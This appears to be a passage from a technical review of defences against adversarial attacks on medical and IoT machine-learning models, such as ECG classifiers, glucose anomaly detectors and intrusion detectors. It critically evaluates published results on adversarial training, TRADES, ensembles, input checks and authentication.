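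A model trained to resist one attack may not resist others. *AI-driven cybersecurity for industrial internet of things*, a review with no medical focus, cites an adversarially trained detector that kept about 98.7% accuracy under FGSM and PGD but only 71.56% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change an input, so larger changes may explain part of this gap. Alsaidlani and colleagues rate adversarial training among the defences least able to cope with new or adaptive attacks in industrial systems.

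Engineers also have to decide which changes the inner search may make. If the only limit is an L∞ budget, an ECG model may learn to resist square waves that no heart produces, and a traffic model may use its capacity to resist impossible packets. *Security Analysis of IoT Traffic Classification Systems Under Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (2026) restricts the search to changes that obey the network protocol and fit the device's normal behaviour, although its traffic is not medical. The smoothed search of Han and colleagues could do the same for ECGs.

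### TRADES

Adversarial training as described so far learns only from altered inputs. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, kept the ordinary loss and added a penalty for predictions that change under attack. They call the method TRADES. It starts from a simple division of the errors:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

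Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that are close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push across. In the hypothetical test of 100 heart recordings described earlier, the model misclassified 10 before the attack, and the attack flipped another 28. If no stronger attack exists, the natural error is 10%, the boundary error is 28%, and the robust error, their sum, is 38%.

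A training program cannot easily minimise a count of errors, so TRADES uses smooth substitutes for both terms. For a model with several classes, it solves

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, x, y) + β · max KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two such lists are equal and grows as they differ more. Zhang and colleagues write the weight β as 1/λ.

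In the original alarm example, the attack lowers the probability of an emergency from 0.55 to 0.46. The divergence between these predictions is about 0.015, and the ordinary loss is 0.60. With β = 1, the total loss is about 0.61, so preventing the change would reduce it only slightly. With β = 6, the total is 0.69, and preventing the change would reduce it more.

The weight β sets how much accuracy on unaltered data the engineer will give up for steadier predictions. When β is zero, TRADES is ordinary training. When β is extremely large, the model can minimise its loss by giving every input the same answer, which no attack can change. Only the ordinary loss trains the model to make the right diagnosis, because the penalty never uses the correct label. A model that misses an arrhythmia just as confidently before and after the attack therefore incurs no penalty.

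A low weight can also make a model look more robust than it is. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on everyday photographs in 100 classes. Two training runs used the same settings, including β = 3, and differed only in their random seeds.

| Training run | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
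|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63 | 24.41 | 20.27 |
| Unstable | 55.93 | 28.72 | 10.42 |

An engineer who used PGD to choose between the two runs would pick the worse model. The unstable run suffered from gradient masking, in which the loss becomes so jagged that gradients no longer lead to adversarial examples, although the examples still exist. An attack that needs no gradients cut its accuracy to 12.15%. With the same batch size and learning rate, Li and colleagues found gradient masking in all ten runs at β = 1, seven of ten at β = 3 and none at β = 6. Tests of TRADES on medical data therefore need at least one attack that doesn't rely on gradients.

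### Limiting how fast outputs can change

Engineers can also build a limit on the model's reactions into its structure. A function g is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input:

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ ‖x − x′‖.

The two-input alarm doesn't have this property under the L∞ measure, because a change of 0.05 in each reading moves its score by 0.35.

Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints*, built a heart classifier called CASLCNet whose last layers are 1-Lipschitz. Each unit in those layers measures the distance between its input x and a stored list of values w:

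u = maxᵢ |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b.

Suppose w is (0.1, 0.2), b is zero and the input is (0.6, 0.3). The gaps between the input and w are 0.5 and 0.1, and the output is the larger gap, 0.5. If an attacker changes each input value by at most 0.05, the output stays between 0.45 and 0.55. When such units are stacked in layers, the final outputs also change by at most 0.05. If one class leads the others by more than twice that amount, the attack can't change the label.

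This bound applies only to the last layers. They receive 512 features from an ordinary convolutional network, which may turn a small change in the ECG into a large change in the features. CASLCNet therefore offers no guarantee against a given change to the recording itself.

A second mechanism adjusts the features, each of which comes from a channel in the network that responds to a particular pattern in the signal. Chen and colleagues saw that adversarial examples produced stronger responses and often activated channels that normal recordings seldom activated. They added a small auxiliary classifier that learns how much each channel matters for each diagnosis and multiplies the channel's response by that weight. During training it uses the weights for the correct diagnosis. In use the correct diagnosis is unknown, so it uses the weights for the diagnosis it predicts. An attack that fools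 the auxiliary classifier would therefore also make it emphasise the wrong channels.

Chen and colleagues trained the network with misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART), a method related to TRADES. MART computes the main loss on the altered recording and multiplies the divergence penalty by one minus the probability that the model gives the correct label on the original. A probability of 0.95 gives the penalty a weight of 0.05, and a probability of 0.20 gives it a weight of 0.80. Training therefore concentrates on recordings that the model classifies poorly even without an attack.

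The tests used two collections. MIT-BIH contains 109,446 heartbeats in five classes, and CPSC2018 supplied 6,400 twelve-lead recordings in nine classes, reduced to eight leads. Training used a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.1 for MIT-BIH and 0.01 for CPSC2018, whose leads each ranged from −1 to 1. The table shows accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack.

| Budget in the test | MIT-BIH (%) | CPSC2018 (%) |
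|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered) | 92.44 | 84.89 |
| 0.01 | 92.18 | 84.89 |
| 0.05 | 90.39 | 82.00 |
| 0.1 | 85.26 | 74.67 |
| 0.2 | 53.28 | Not tested |
| 0.3 | 23.24 | Not tested |

On MIT-BIH, accuracy fell steeply when the attack budget exceeded the one used in training, as it did for the digit network. Smoothed attacks like those Han and colleagues designed lowered accuracy less, to 89.63% at a budget of 0.1 and 78.17% at 0.3.

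The paper's headline result is a robust accuracy of 91.03% on MIT-BIH, but the measured accuracy at a budget of 0.1 is 85.26%. The headline figure is higher because it is a composite, which matches the geometric mean of clean accuracy and the average accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.1. Chen and colleagues give 0.3 as the largest budget for this dataset, and the same calculation up to 0.3 would produce about 78%.

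The problem is more serious on CPSC2018, where robust accuracy at a budget of 0.01 is at most about 61%, well below the 83.01% in the paper's summary. A multi-step version of FGSM with momentum cut accuracy to 61.33% at that budget, but PGD left it exactly where it was without an attack, and single-step FGSM raised it to 86.67%. PGD should come close to the momentum attack, so gradient masking is a plausible explanation. The distance units may contribute, since each unit's output depends only on the largest gap and the gradient through the others is zero.

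Chen and colleagues report composite scores for undefended networks but not their accuracy on clean data, so the defence's effect on that accuracy is unknown. The composite scores suggest that CASLCNet's structure achieves little by itself on MIT-BIH. With ordinary training, CASLCNet scored 53.04% and a standard residual network scored 56.79%. With MART, CASLCNet scored 91.03% and the residual network scored 68.81%.

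The choice of training method made little difference on MIT-BIH, where CASLCNet scored 91.02% with standard adversarial training, 88.04% with TRADES and 91.03% with MART. On CPSC2018 the respective scores were 52.34%, 74.58% and 83.01%, but these come from the doubtful PGD test. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the scores were 86.25% on MIT-BIH and 60.89% on CPSC2018. The team did not try AutoAttack or any black-box attack, or an adaptive attack on the auxiliary classifier.

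### Ensembles that rely on different features

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks. This helps little if the networks have all learned the same fragile patterns, because a change that fools one will often fool the rest. In *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, Wiedeman and Wang (2024) tried two ways of making the networks differ.

Their decorrelation method compares the features in the last hidden layer of two networks. For each batch of recordings, it finds the linear formula that best predicts the second network's features from the first's. SS_total is the variation in the second network's features, and SS_res is the part that the formula fails to predict. Training adds the loss

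L_R = log(SS_total + c) − log(SS_res + c),

where c is a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. If SS_total is 100 and SS_res is 20, the first network's features predict 80% of the variation and the loss is about 1.61. If SS_res rises to 90, they predict only 10% and the loss falls to 0.11. The networks can lower this loss by learning different features, while the ordinary loss keeps those features useful for diagnosis.

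Fourier partitioning is simpler. It uses two filters to split each ECG into separate sets of frequencies and trains different networks on each set. A slow drift in the trace would then mainly affect the networks trained on low frequencies.

Neither decorrelation nor partitioning needs adversarial examples during training. Ordinary training took about six hours per network, decorrelation added roughly ten minutes, and partitioning added no noticeable time. Wiedeman and Wang also added adversarial training to some ensembles. They attacked whole ensembles with full knowledge of every network, using PGD and smoothed perturbations. The table gives accuracy on the single-lead recordings from the 2017 competition, which Han and colleagues also used.

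| Ensemble | Unaltered (%) | PGD, ε = 10 (%) | PGD, ε = 50 (%) | Smoothed, ε = 50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.82 | 66.82 | 2.81 | 3.28 |
| Decorrelated | 84.41 | 68.23 | 15.12 | 12.08 |
| Decorrelated and partitioned | 85.58 | 58.97 | 5.63 | 3.87 |
| Adversarially trained | 83.35 | 78.55 | 53.34 | 59.20 |
| Decorrelated and adversarially trained | 80.07 | 76.79 | 58.62 | 62.37 |

Even the ordinary ensemble kept 68.93% accuracy against smoothed attacks with ε = 10, compared with about 23% for the single network in Han and colleagues' study. The networks and attack settings differ, but it may also be harder to fool several networks with one small change. This advantage disappears at ε = 50, where decorrelation alone helps a little and adversarial training helps much more.

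On the twelve-lead CPSC 2018 recordings, adversarial training cut clean accuracy from 80.28% to 58.37%. Under PGD with a budget of 0.05, accuracy was 13.46% for the ordinary ensemble, 21.75% after adversarial training, and 33.96% with both adversarial training and decorrelation. Wiedeman and Wang suspect that these longer, more complex inputs need larger networks. Decorrelation and partitioning together left clean accuracy at 80.28% but lowered accuracy under the same PGD attack to 8.76%.

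The stronger argument for diverse networks is that they disagree when an attack succeeds, so the system can refer the recording to a clinician. Wiedeman and Wang counted an outcome as good if the ensemble was right and confident or wrong and uncertain, and averaged the result over many uncertainty thresholds. Under PGD with ε = 50 on the single-lead data, the decorrelated and partitioned ensemble scored 67.72%, against 57.19% for the adversarially trained one and 17.49% for the ordinary one.

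The decorrelated and partitioned ensemble diagnosed only 5.63% of those recordings correctly, so nearly all of its score came from flagging its own errors. A clinic could use it only if cardiologists had time to read the recordings it refers. The tests also leave out AutoAttack and black-box attacks. An attacker who knew about the referral rule might search for a change that makes all the networks give the same wrong diagnosis.

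### Distilling a robust model into a small one

Adversarial training works best on large networks, but medical devices often have room only for small ones. In knowledge distillation, a large "teacher" network is trained first, and a small "student" then learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities as well as the correct labels. A teacher might give an ECG a 70% chance of atrial fibrillation, 25% of another rhythm and 5% of a normal one. These probabilities show which rhythms resemble each other, which a single label does not. Qingxue Zhang and co-authors proposed distillation to make ECG analysis efficient enough for small devices.

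Engineers can also pass on robustness by attacking the student during training and teaching it to give the altered input the same probabilities that the teacher gives the original. Without this step, a student could match the teacher on every training record and still behave differently close to those records. Distillation can also make a model look robust when it resists only weak attacks, as with defensive distillation, the earlier method that Carlini and Wagner broke.

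Al-Fawa'reh and Kaosar designed Manifold-Aware Robust Defense (MARD) for models small enough to run on medical devices. It uses a teacher model, trained with graph-based manifold regularisation and manifold mixup, to train a compact student model.

A manifold is a lower-dimensional surface within a higher-dimensional space. For example, any two of a network flow's packet count, mean packet size and total bytes determine the third, so real flows lie on a surface within the three-dimensional space of possible values. Full records have many more features, with similar links between them.

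Graph-based regularisation connects each training record to others like it. In its usual form, it adds the penalty

Σ aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the network's internal features for two records, and aᵢⱼ is larger the more similar the records are. If two nearly identical floods have a link of 0.9 and internal features 2 units apart, they add 3.6 to the penalty. Bringing the features to within 0.5 units reduces this to 0.225. The teacher thus learns to treat similar traffic similarly, which leaves fewer abrupt changes for an attacker to find.

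Manifold mixup blends the internal features of two records and blends their labels in the same proportion:

h = λhᵢ + (1 − λ)hⱼ, y = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ.

Here λ is a random share between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.7 for a flood and a normal message, the teacher should give the blend a 70% probability of being a flood. The teacher's output then changes gradually between the two classes. Blending the raw rows would produce traffic that is 70% TCP and 30% UDP, which can't exist, so it makes sense to blend inside the network, as MARD does at several hidden layers.

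Neither technique requires adversarial examples, and both mainly affect how the model behaves on real records and on points between them. An attack such as PGD can move a record outside the range of real traffic, where the training has less control over the model's behaviour. This weakness matters less if the attacker has to send feasible packets.

Al-Fawa'reh and Kaosar tested MARD with white-box and black-box attacks, including DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack, an attack on decision trees, PGD and an iterative attack closely related to PGD. They report clean accuracy comparable to that of undefended models and minimal losses under attack. How much protection this shows depends on the attack budgets and on how many altered records remained feasible. They name neither AutoAttack nor an attack adapted to the defence.

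Research on photographs suggests that the effect of mixing on robustness depends on how it is combined with distillation. In *Understanding the Role of Mixup in Knowledge Distillation* (2022), a student trained with only 10% mixed pairs resisted two attacks well. But adding mixing to two other distillation methods, which copy the teacher's internal features, made the students less robust.

### Decision trees

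Small medical devices often use decision trees to detect network attacks, because trees need little computation and people can read their rules. Most of the defences above don't work on trees. Adversarial training, TRADES and decorrelation adjust parameters by following a gradient, but trees have no gradient and are built by choosing one threshold at a time.

Tree models can be attacked even though they lack gradients. In *Beyond Input Stability*, a preprint on embedded medical models, a random forest detected 96.2% of arrhythmias in unaltered MIT-BIH heartbeats. Detection fell to 50.9% under FGSM and to 45.3% under an attack transferred from a substitute model. The FGSM examples presumably also relied on an approximation of the forest that has gradients.

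Developers can retrain a decision tree on altered records, as Vitorino and colleagues did with general network traffic. The new tree may have entirely different thresholds, so the developer has to attack it and retrain again. Each round requires building the tree from scratch, whereas a neural network needs only a small adjustment to its parameters.

Another approach is to allow for the attacker when choosing each threshold in a decision tree. Suppose packet size separates floods from normal traffic perfectly, but the two groups are only 0.02 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Message frequency separates 95% of the records correctly, with a gap of 0.30. Ordinary training would split on packet size. If an attacker can move either value by 0.05, records close to the packet-size threshold can cross it, while the 95% that message frequency separates stay on the correct side of a threshold in the middle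 of its gap. Training for the worst case would therefore split on message frequency, which misclassifies 5% of unaltered traffic.

*M4D* (Al-Fawa’reh, Kaosar and Abu-Khalaf, 2026) presents a defence specifically for decision trees in medical networks, based on a method called manifold entanglement. Entanglement generally means combining several measurements in each value that the model reads, so that an attacker can't easily cross a threshold by changing one measurement. However, mixed values are harder for security staff to interpret, which could weaken one of the main reasons for using a tree.

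M4D kept accuracy above 90% under five attacks on CICIoMT2024 and on intensive-care data, higher than six other defences. That figure means less if most of the test records belong to one class. In the version of CICIoMT2024 that Nishad and colleagues used, about 96% of the test records were attacks, so a detector that labelled everything an attack would also exceed 90%. Separate detection and false-alarm rates would show whether the tree still correctly classifies normal traffic from medical devices.

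## Defences that check the input

Some defences examine each input before the system acts on it. They either clean the data or flag suspicious data for rejection. A manufacturer can add such a check without retraining the diagnostic model, but the check may also reject genuine readings that a patient's treatment may depend on.

### Feature squeezing and denoising

Feature squeezing makes a coarser copy of an input and compares the model's answers to the two versions. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, developed it for images, either reducing the number of colour levels or smoothing neighbouring pixels. Neither step should change the answer on a genuine photograph much, but either may destroy a carefully computed alteration. The check calculates

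score = Σ |g(x) − g(squeeze(x))|,

where g(x) is the list of class probabilities and the sum covers all classes. The score lies between 0 and 2, and the system flags an input whose score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the two-input alarm described earlier rounds each reading to the nearest 0.1 as its squeezing step. A patient has a heart rate of 0.6 and a saturation of 0.3, and an attacker silences the alarm by sending 0.57 and 0.33. The probability of an emergency is 0.50 for the false readings and 0.55 for the rounded ones, which gives a score of about 0.10. A threshold of 0.05 would catch the attack, but it would also flag a patient whose genuine readings are 0.57 and 0.33, because the two inputs are identical.

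The inventors' follow-up, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), recommends comparing the model's answers on the original and squeezed inputs. It warns that using only the answer on the squeezed input could give attackers a new weakness to exploit. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) notes that the original detector was 99.74% accurate on a test set in which half the images were adversarial, but describes how informed attackers can defeat it with images that the model misclassifies in the same way before and after squeezing. In the alarm example, an attacker could send 0.5 and 0.3. Rounding does not change these values, so the score is zero and the alarm does not sound. The check forces the attacker to make a larger change, 0.1 instead of 0.03, but does not prevent the attack.

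Denoising gives the model a cleaned version of the input. On an ECG, averaging neighbouring samples would remove much of a jagged adversarial change, but probably not the smoothed changes used by Han and colleagues. Another option is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a signal into a short code and rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on few arrhythmias may rebuild one as a normal rhythm, which would remove the evidence of disease.

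A safer use of an autoencoder is to measure how badly it rebuilds a signal and treat a large error as a sign of tampering. Naik, Surendranath and colleagues (2025) do this for ECG, blood oxygen and temperature readings in *Hybrid deep learning-enabled framework for enhancing security, data integrity, and operational performance*. Their tampered test data contained random noise, missing samples, clipped signals and shifted timestamps. Nobody tuned these changes against the model, so the results are little evidence of how well it would detect adversarial examples.

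### Anomaly detection

An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and flags anything too different. It is usually judged by its recall, the share of altered readings that it flags, and its precision, the share of flagged readings that were altered.

Elnawawy and colleagues tested three detectors on glucose data. A nearest-neighbour detector compares each new reading with the seven most similar ones in its training data. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around normal readings. MAD-GAN, a generative adversarial network, learns how several measurements normally change together over 12 readings, or about an hour.

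Illness produces unusual readings, as attacks do. A detector trained on many people with frequent high glucose may accept a false reading of 200 mg/dL as ordinary, while one trained only on people with steady glucose may reject a true reading of 200 mg/dL.

### Risk profiling

In *Learning from the Good Ones*, Elnawawy and colleagues asked which patients' data make the best training material for a detector. They used their earlier glucose attack on 12 people with type 1 diabetes and worked in five steps:

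1. Simulate the attack on every patient.
2. Score the harm at each point in time with the severity-weighted formula given earlier, R = S × (y − f(x))². If the attack raises a forecast from 90 mg/dL (normal) to 210 (high), the weight is 32 and the risk is 32 × (90 − 210)² = 460,800.
3. Join each patient's scores into a risk profile over time.
4. Cluster the profiles. The method repeatedly joins the most similar profiles into larger groups, and the team divided the resulting tree in two. Three patients formed the less vulnerable group and nine the more vulnerable one.
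5. Train the detectors on the three less vulnerable patients only.

The table compares these detectors with ones trained on all 12 patients. The changes are relative, so a 27.5% increase would raise a recall of 0.60 to about 0.77. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | +27.5% | −5% | +7.3% |
| One-class support vector machine | +16.8% | +7.5% | +10.9% |
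| MAD-GAN | No change (already 100%) | Little or no change | Not stated |

For the first two detectors, training on three random patients (averaged over ten draws) or on the more vulnerable patients gave lower recall than training on the less vulnerable ones. The gains therefore depended on which patients were chosen, not just on using less data. For MAD-GAN, the best detector, the only benefit was a 75% smaller training set.

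The attack's lower limit of 125 mg/dL also made the test fairly easy, since a rule that flagged all readings of 125 or more would have a recall of 100%. The rule would be useless in practice, because it would also flag every genuine high reading. Elnawawy and colleagues compared training sets but did not compare their detectors with this rule.

The paper lists four limitations. The method assumes that new patients resemble those in the training data, so a profile built on older people may fail for younger ones. The profiles are fixed, although a patient's condition changes. The study covers only one medical system and one attack. Poorly chosen severity weights could also put patients in the wrong group.

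Their follow-up, *ROAST*, adds three more attacks, two more detectors, and data on deaths and sepsis in hospital patients. It also adds some altered readings from the less vulnerable patients to the training data, so that the detector doesn't learn too narrow a definition of normal. Average recall rose by 16.2% under the original attack and by 3.93% under FGSM. Under PGD, recall was 0.62, slightly below the 0.65 of detectors trained on data from all patients plus altered readings.

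The largest gain, 89.8%, is weak evidence. In that test, the attacker set pacemaker rates of 150 to 200 beats per minute, while the highest genuine rate in the dataset was 130. Rejecting every rate above 130 would have caught all the false values with no false alarms.

*ROAST* also drops the clinical severity weights. It multiplies the squared change in the reading by a number estimated from the data, 10.78 for glucose. That number is the same for every patient, so it can't affect how the method groups them, and clinical harm no longer influences which patients the method selects for training.

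### Patients whose readings vary more

Training a detector on data from all patients can protect some of them less well than others. A nearest-neighbour detector trained on all 12 patients missed many more false glucose readings for one patient than for another. The first patient's glucose often exceeded 130 mg/dL without any attack, so falsely high readings did not stand out.

Training on steadier patients seems to reduce this gap. In *ROAST*, average recall for the more vulnerable patients rose from 0.65 to 0.71, close to the 0.72 for the less vulnerable group. But the paper doesn't give separate false-alarm rates for the two groups. It attributes the nearest-neighbour detector's loss of precision on glucose data to genuine readings from the patients left out of training, so those patients probably received the extra false alarms. Under FGSM, that detector's precision fell from 0.60 to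 0.39, so about six in ten of its warnings were false.

Suppose a detector rejects a third of genuine high readings. A glucose monitor that takes a reading every five minutes produces 288 a day. A patient whose glucose is high 10% of the time would have about 10 genuine readings rejected each day, and one whose glucose is high half the time would have 48. The second patient's diabetes is less well controlled, and that patient probably needs the system more. Setting a separate threshold for each patient would reduce these false alarms, but a looser threshold would also let more false highs through.

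### Monitors trained with safety rules

Medical knowledge can help a detector distinguish dangerous situations from merely unusual ones. An early example is the artificial pancreas monitor in *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh, 2022). It reads glucose, the insulin still active in the body and the controller's next command, and predicts whether that command will lead to harm.

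They wrote 12 safety rules. One says that if glucose is below 70 mg/dL, any command other than stopping insulin is unsafe. Another says that if glucose is above its target, stopping insulin is unsafe. During training, a penalty applies when the monitor disagrees with the rules:

loss = ordinary loss + w · |p − I|.

Here p is the monitor's prediction, I is 1 if the situation matches any rule and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight of the rules. Suppose w is 0.5, glucose is 65 and the controller keeps insulin running. The penalty is 0.45 if the monitor predicts a 0.1 chance of harm, and 0.05 if it predicts a 0.9 chance.

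The team trained two kinds of network, a simple feedforward network and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), and tested them on two simulators with 20 patient profiles. The table shows F1 scores on unaltered data.

| Monitor | First simulator | Second simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Feedforward network | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Feedforward network trained with rules | 0.91 | 0.82 |
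| LSTM | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| LSTM trained with rules | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The rules improved the feedforward network but lowered the LSTM's score on both simulators, although Zhou and colleagues say that robustness improved without reducing accuracy. They measured robustness by counting how often a small change to the input altered the monitor's prediction. Training with rules reduced this by up to 54.2% on average under FGSM and by up to 22.2% under random noise. The measure ignores whether the original prediction was correct, so a monitor that always predicted "safe" would count as perfectly robust.

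The rules offer much less protection against large false readings. If an attacker replaces a true glucose value of 65 with 200, the rule for low glucose no longer applies. The rule for high glucose then marks stopping insulin as unsafe, even though the patient needs to stop it.

### A filter for plausible readings

A simpler use of medical knowledge is to reject impossible values, such as a body temperature of 45 °C. The physiological plausibility filter in DSTAN-Med, the detector of Hasan and colleagues, instead cancels warnings from a neural network that checks recent readings for attacks. It cancels a warning when every reading is within a plausible range and has changed by no more than a plausible amount since the previous one. The table gives some of the limits for bedside monitors.

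| Measurement | Plausible range | Largest plausible change per step |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 20 to 300 | 5 |
| Blood oxygen (%) | 50 to 100 | 1 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 50 to 260 | 7.5 |
| Temperature (°C) | 32.0 to 42.5 | 0.1 |

The filter can remove false alarms, but it can't detect an attack that the network missed, and it can discard correct warnings. Suppose a patient's blood oxygen falls to 84% while an attacker keeps the reported value at 96%. The network may flag the reading because it doesn't fit the patient's rapid breathing and heart rate. But 96% is plausible and isn't changing, so if the other readings are also within their limits, the filter cancels the warning.

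Hasan and colleagues argue that an attacker without detailed knowledge of the patient can't deceive clinicians while staying within all the limits. The frozen reading is a counterexample, and the attacker they assume knows the plausible ranges.

DSTAN-Med was tested on two sets of intensive-care recordings and one from wearable sensors. It detected 68.2% to 73.3% of the weakest attacks, 7.4 to 8.3 percentage points more than the best of the four other detectors. Much of this advantage probably comes from the network, which compares readings across sensors as well as over time. The filter raised precision by about four points on each dataset.

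The paper reports that the filter causes almost no loss of detection, which is hard to reconcile with how it describes the filter. A constant offset exceeds the limit on change only when it starts and stops, so the filter should cancel many correct warnings in between. On one test, detection rose from 88.4% to 88.6% with the filter, although cancelling warnings can't increase the number of attacks detected. The two figures may come from different training runs.

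The attacks used the fixed patterns described earlier and altered one sensor at a time. Hasan and colleagues say that coordinated attacks on several sensors, and attacks by someone with full knowledge of the detector, still need testing.

### Changes in feature attributions

An adversarial example may look normal but make the model rely on unusual features. Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, used this idea to protect an intrusion detection system. SHAP is a method that divides a model's output among its input features:

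f(x) ≈ φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ,

where φ₀ is the average output and each other φ is one feature's contribution. For the two-input alarm, suppose the average heart rate is 0.4 and the average saturation is 0.6, so the average score is −1.6. A patient with readings of 0.6 and 0.3 has contributions of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 from heart rate and −4 × (−0.3) = 1.2 from saturation. Together with the average, they give the alarm's score of 0.2.

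In a linear model like this, the contributions are only rescaled readings, so they contain no new information. In a neural network, a feature's contribution also depends on the other features, so an attack may disturb the pattern of contributions more visibly than it disturbs the data.

Sharma and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the contributions for unaltered traffic. It flags a record if its error in rebuilding the contributions exceeds 0.02. About 99% of unaltered validation records had errors below this threshold. They compared the autoencoder with a detector trained on FGSM examples. Each row of the table covers 10,000 test records.

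| Type of error | Attribution check | Comparison detector |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered records wrongly flagged | 45 | 265 |
| FGSM examples missed | 52 | 1,023 |
| PGD examples missed | 0 | 790 |
| DeepFool examples missed | 96 | 3,351 |

The data came from CICIoT2023, a general Internet of Things dataset, so the results are not for medical traffic. The attacks changed table rows without stated rules for keeping the traffic feasible. Under FGSM, the time between packets rose from 33rd to second in the ranking of features by contribution. Under PGD, the contribution of Telnet, an old protocol for remote login, rose sharply. The check may partly be detecting rows that no device could send, which a few validity rules could also catch.

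Two details in the paper add to the doubt about its results. It lists identical contributions for FGSM and DeepFool across all 39 features, although the two attacks work differently. Its formula also uses training contributions only from records of network attacks. If the unaltered test records were chosen in the same way, the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic is unknown.

The attackers had full knowledge of the intrusion detection system but did not try to fool the attribution check. Calculating contributions also takes more computation than running the model once. Sharma and colleagues ran the method on a data-centre graphics processor, although they call it suitable for devices with limited resources.

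### After a reading is rejected

Rejecting a reading does not treat the patient. Naik and colleagues give each device a trust score,

T = 1 − (αA + β(1 − C) + γR),

where A is the share of the device's readings that look anomalous, C is the model's confidence, R is the autoencoder's error, and the weights α, β and γ add up to 1. The system blends each new score with the old one. If the result falls below a threshold, it can flag the device for review, slow its transmissions, or ignore it for some minutes.

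Ignoring a device could be dangerous in an emergency, when readings are most unusual. Suppose a heart monitor has a trust score of 0.95, the patient's heart rhythm becomes chaotic, and each new five-second window scores only 0.2. If each update combines 90% of the old trust score with 10% of the new window's score, trust falls below 0.5 after nine windows, and the system would start ignoring the monitor 45 seconds into the emergency. An attacker who can imitate the device could also send strange data to make the system ignore it.

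*ROAST* assumes a system in which the patient may review a flagged reading and the device may repeat the measurement. Repeating it helps if the cause was a loose sensor. If an attacker controls the connection, the second reading will be false too, so the new measurement should bypass that connection, for example through a finger-prick test on a separate meter.

The right response depends on which mistake would do more harm. The table suggests responses for three kinds of system.

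| System | Danger of ignoring the reading | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin advice app | The patient gets no advice, or advice based on old data | Withhold the new dose and ask for a finger-prick test |
| Automatic insulin pump | The controller continues with outdated readings | Block extra insulin, alert the patient and switch to a tested fallback |
| Bedside monitor | Staff miss an emergency | Sound the alarm, mark the reading as unverified and have a nurse check the patient |

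The first response would prevent a harmful dose of 2.5 units for the hypothetical patient with a true glucose of 65 and a false forecast of 235. If the forecast were genuine, the patient would only wait a few minutes for the dose. A pump is harder to make safe. Returning to a preset background rate may be reasonable after an ordinary sensor fault, but a false high reading can hide a real low, and background insulin would then lower glucose further.

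The FDA has final guidance on closed-loop devices, which adjust treatment automatically using sensor readings. According to a summary by RegDesk, a regulatory information company, the guidance defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it stops operating because it detected a fault. FDA Law Blog's *Keeping the Patient in the Loop* notes that the earlier draft listed fallback modes among possible safety features. A manufacturer that adds an input check should decide whether a rejected reading triggers this mode, and test what happens if rejections continue for hours.

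Some systems try to correct the treatment as well. In *KnowSafe*, Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023) combine safety rules with learned forecasts to predict a hazard and choose a corrective action. They report no missed hazards in tests on two simulated artificial pancreases and two sets of real diabetes data. *KnowSafe* addresses attacks and faults that affect the controller, so its correction could also be wrong if the glucose readings are false. Venugopalan and colleagues make people part of the defence in GlucOS, which seven people have used. A person may notice symptoms that the data do not show, but this defence works less well at night.

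### An attacker who knows the check

An attacker who knows about a check can add it to the search for a harmful input:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and s(x + δ) ≤ τ,

where s is the check's score and τ is its threshold. Feature squeezing failed against this kind of adaptive attack. The attackers in *ROAST* did not know about the detector, and its authors expect that one who did could lower recall, particularly for detectors with usable gradients.

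A check can still be worthwhile if the inputs that pass it do less harm or take longer to have an effect. Suppose an insulin app rejects any glucose reading that differs from the last by more than 10 mg/dL. An attacker who wants to move the reported value from 65 to 195 then needs 13 readings, or 65 minutes, instead of one. During that time, the patient may feel unwell or take a finger-prick test. The limit does not prevent the attack, and it could delay the response to a real rapid fall. The app should therefore warn the patient about rejected readings, even though it does not use them to set a dose.

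### Comparing devices and authenticating data

Comparing readings from different devices makes an attack harder if the attacker has to compromise each device separately. A pulse sensor and an ECG should show nearly the same heart rate, so changing only one of them produces a mismatch. But if both devices send their data through the same phone, an attacker who controls the phone can alter both readings so that they still match. In the alarm benchmark of Ugwuabonyi and Perkins, replaying the two signals together silenced more alarms than replaying the pulse signal alone. The comparison is therefore most useful when the devices have separate connections and do not share software.

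Authentication checks where a reading came from instead of how plausible it looks. The sensor and the server share a secret key, and the sensor uses it to compute a short code from the reading, its own identity and a message number. If an attacker changes a reading from 65 to 200 in transit, the code no longer matches. If the attacker resends yesterday's genuine reading of 200, the code matches but the message number is out of date. Unlike an anomaly detector, this check is no less reliable for patients whose readings vary a lot.

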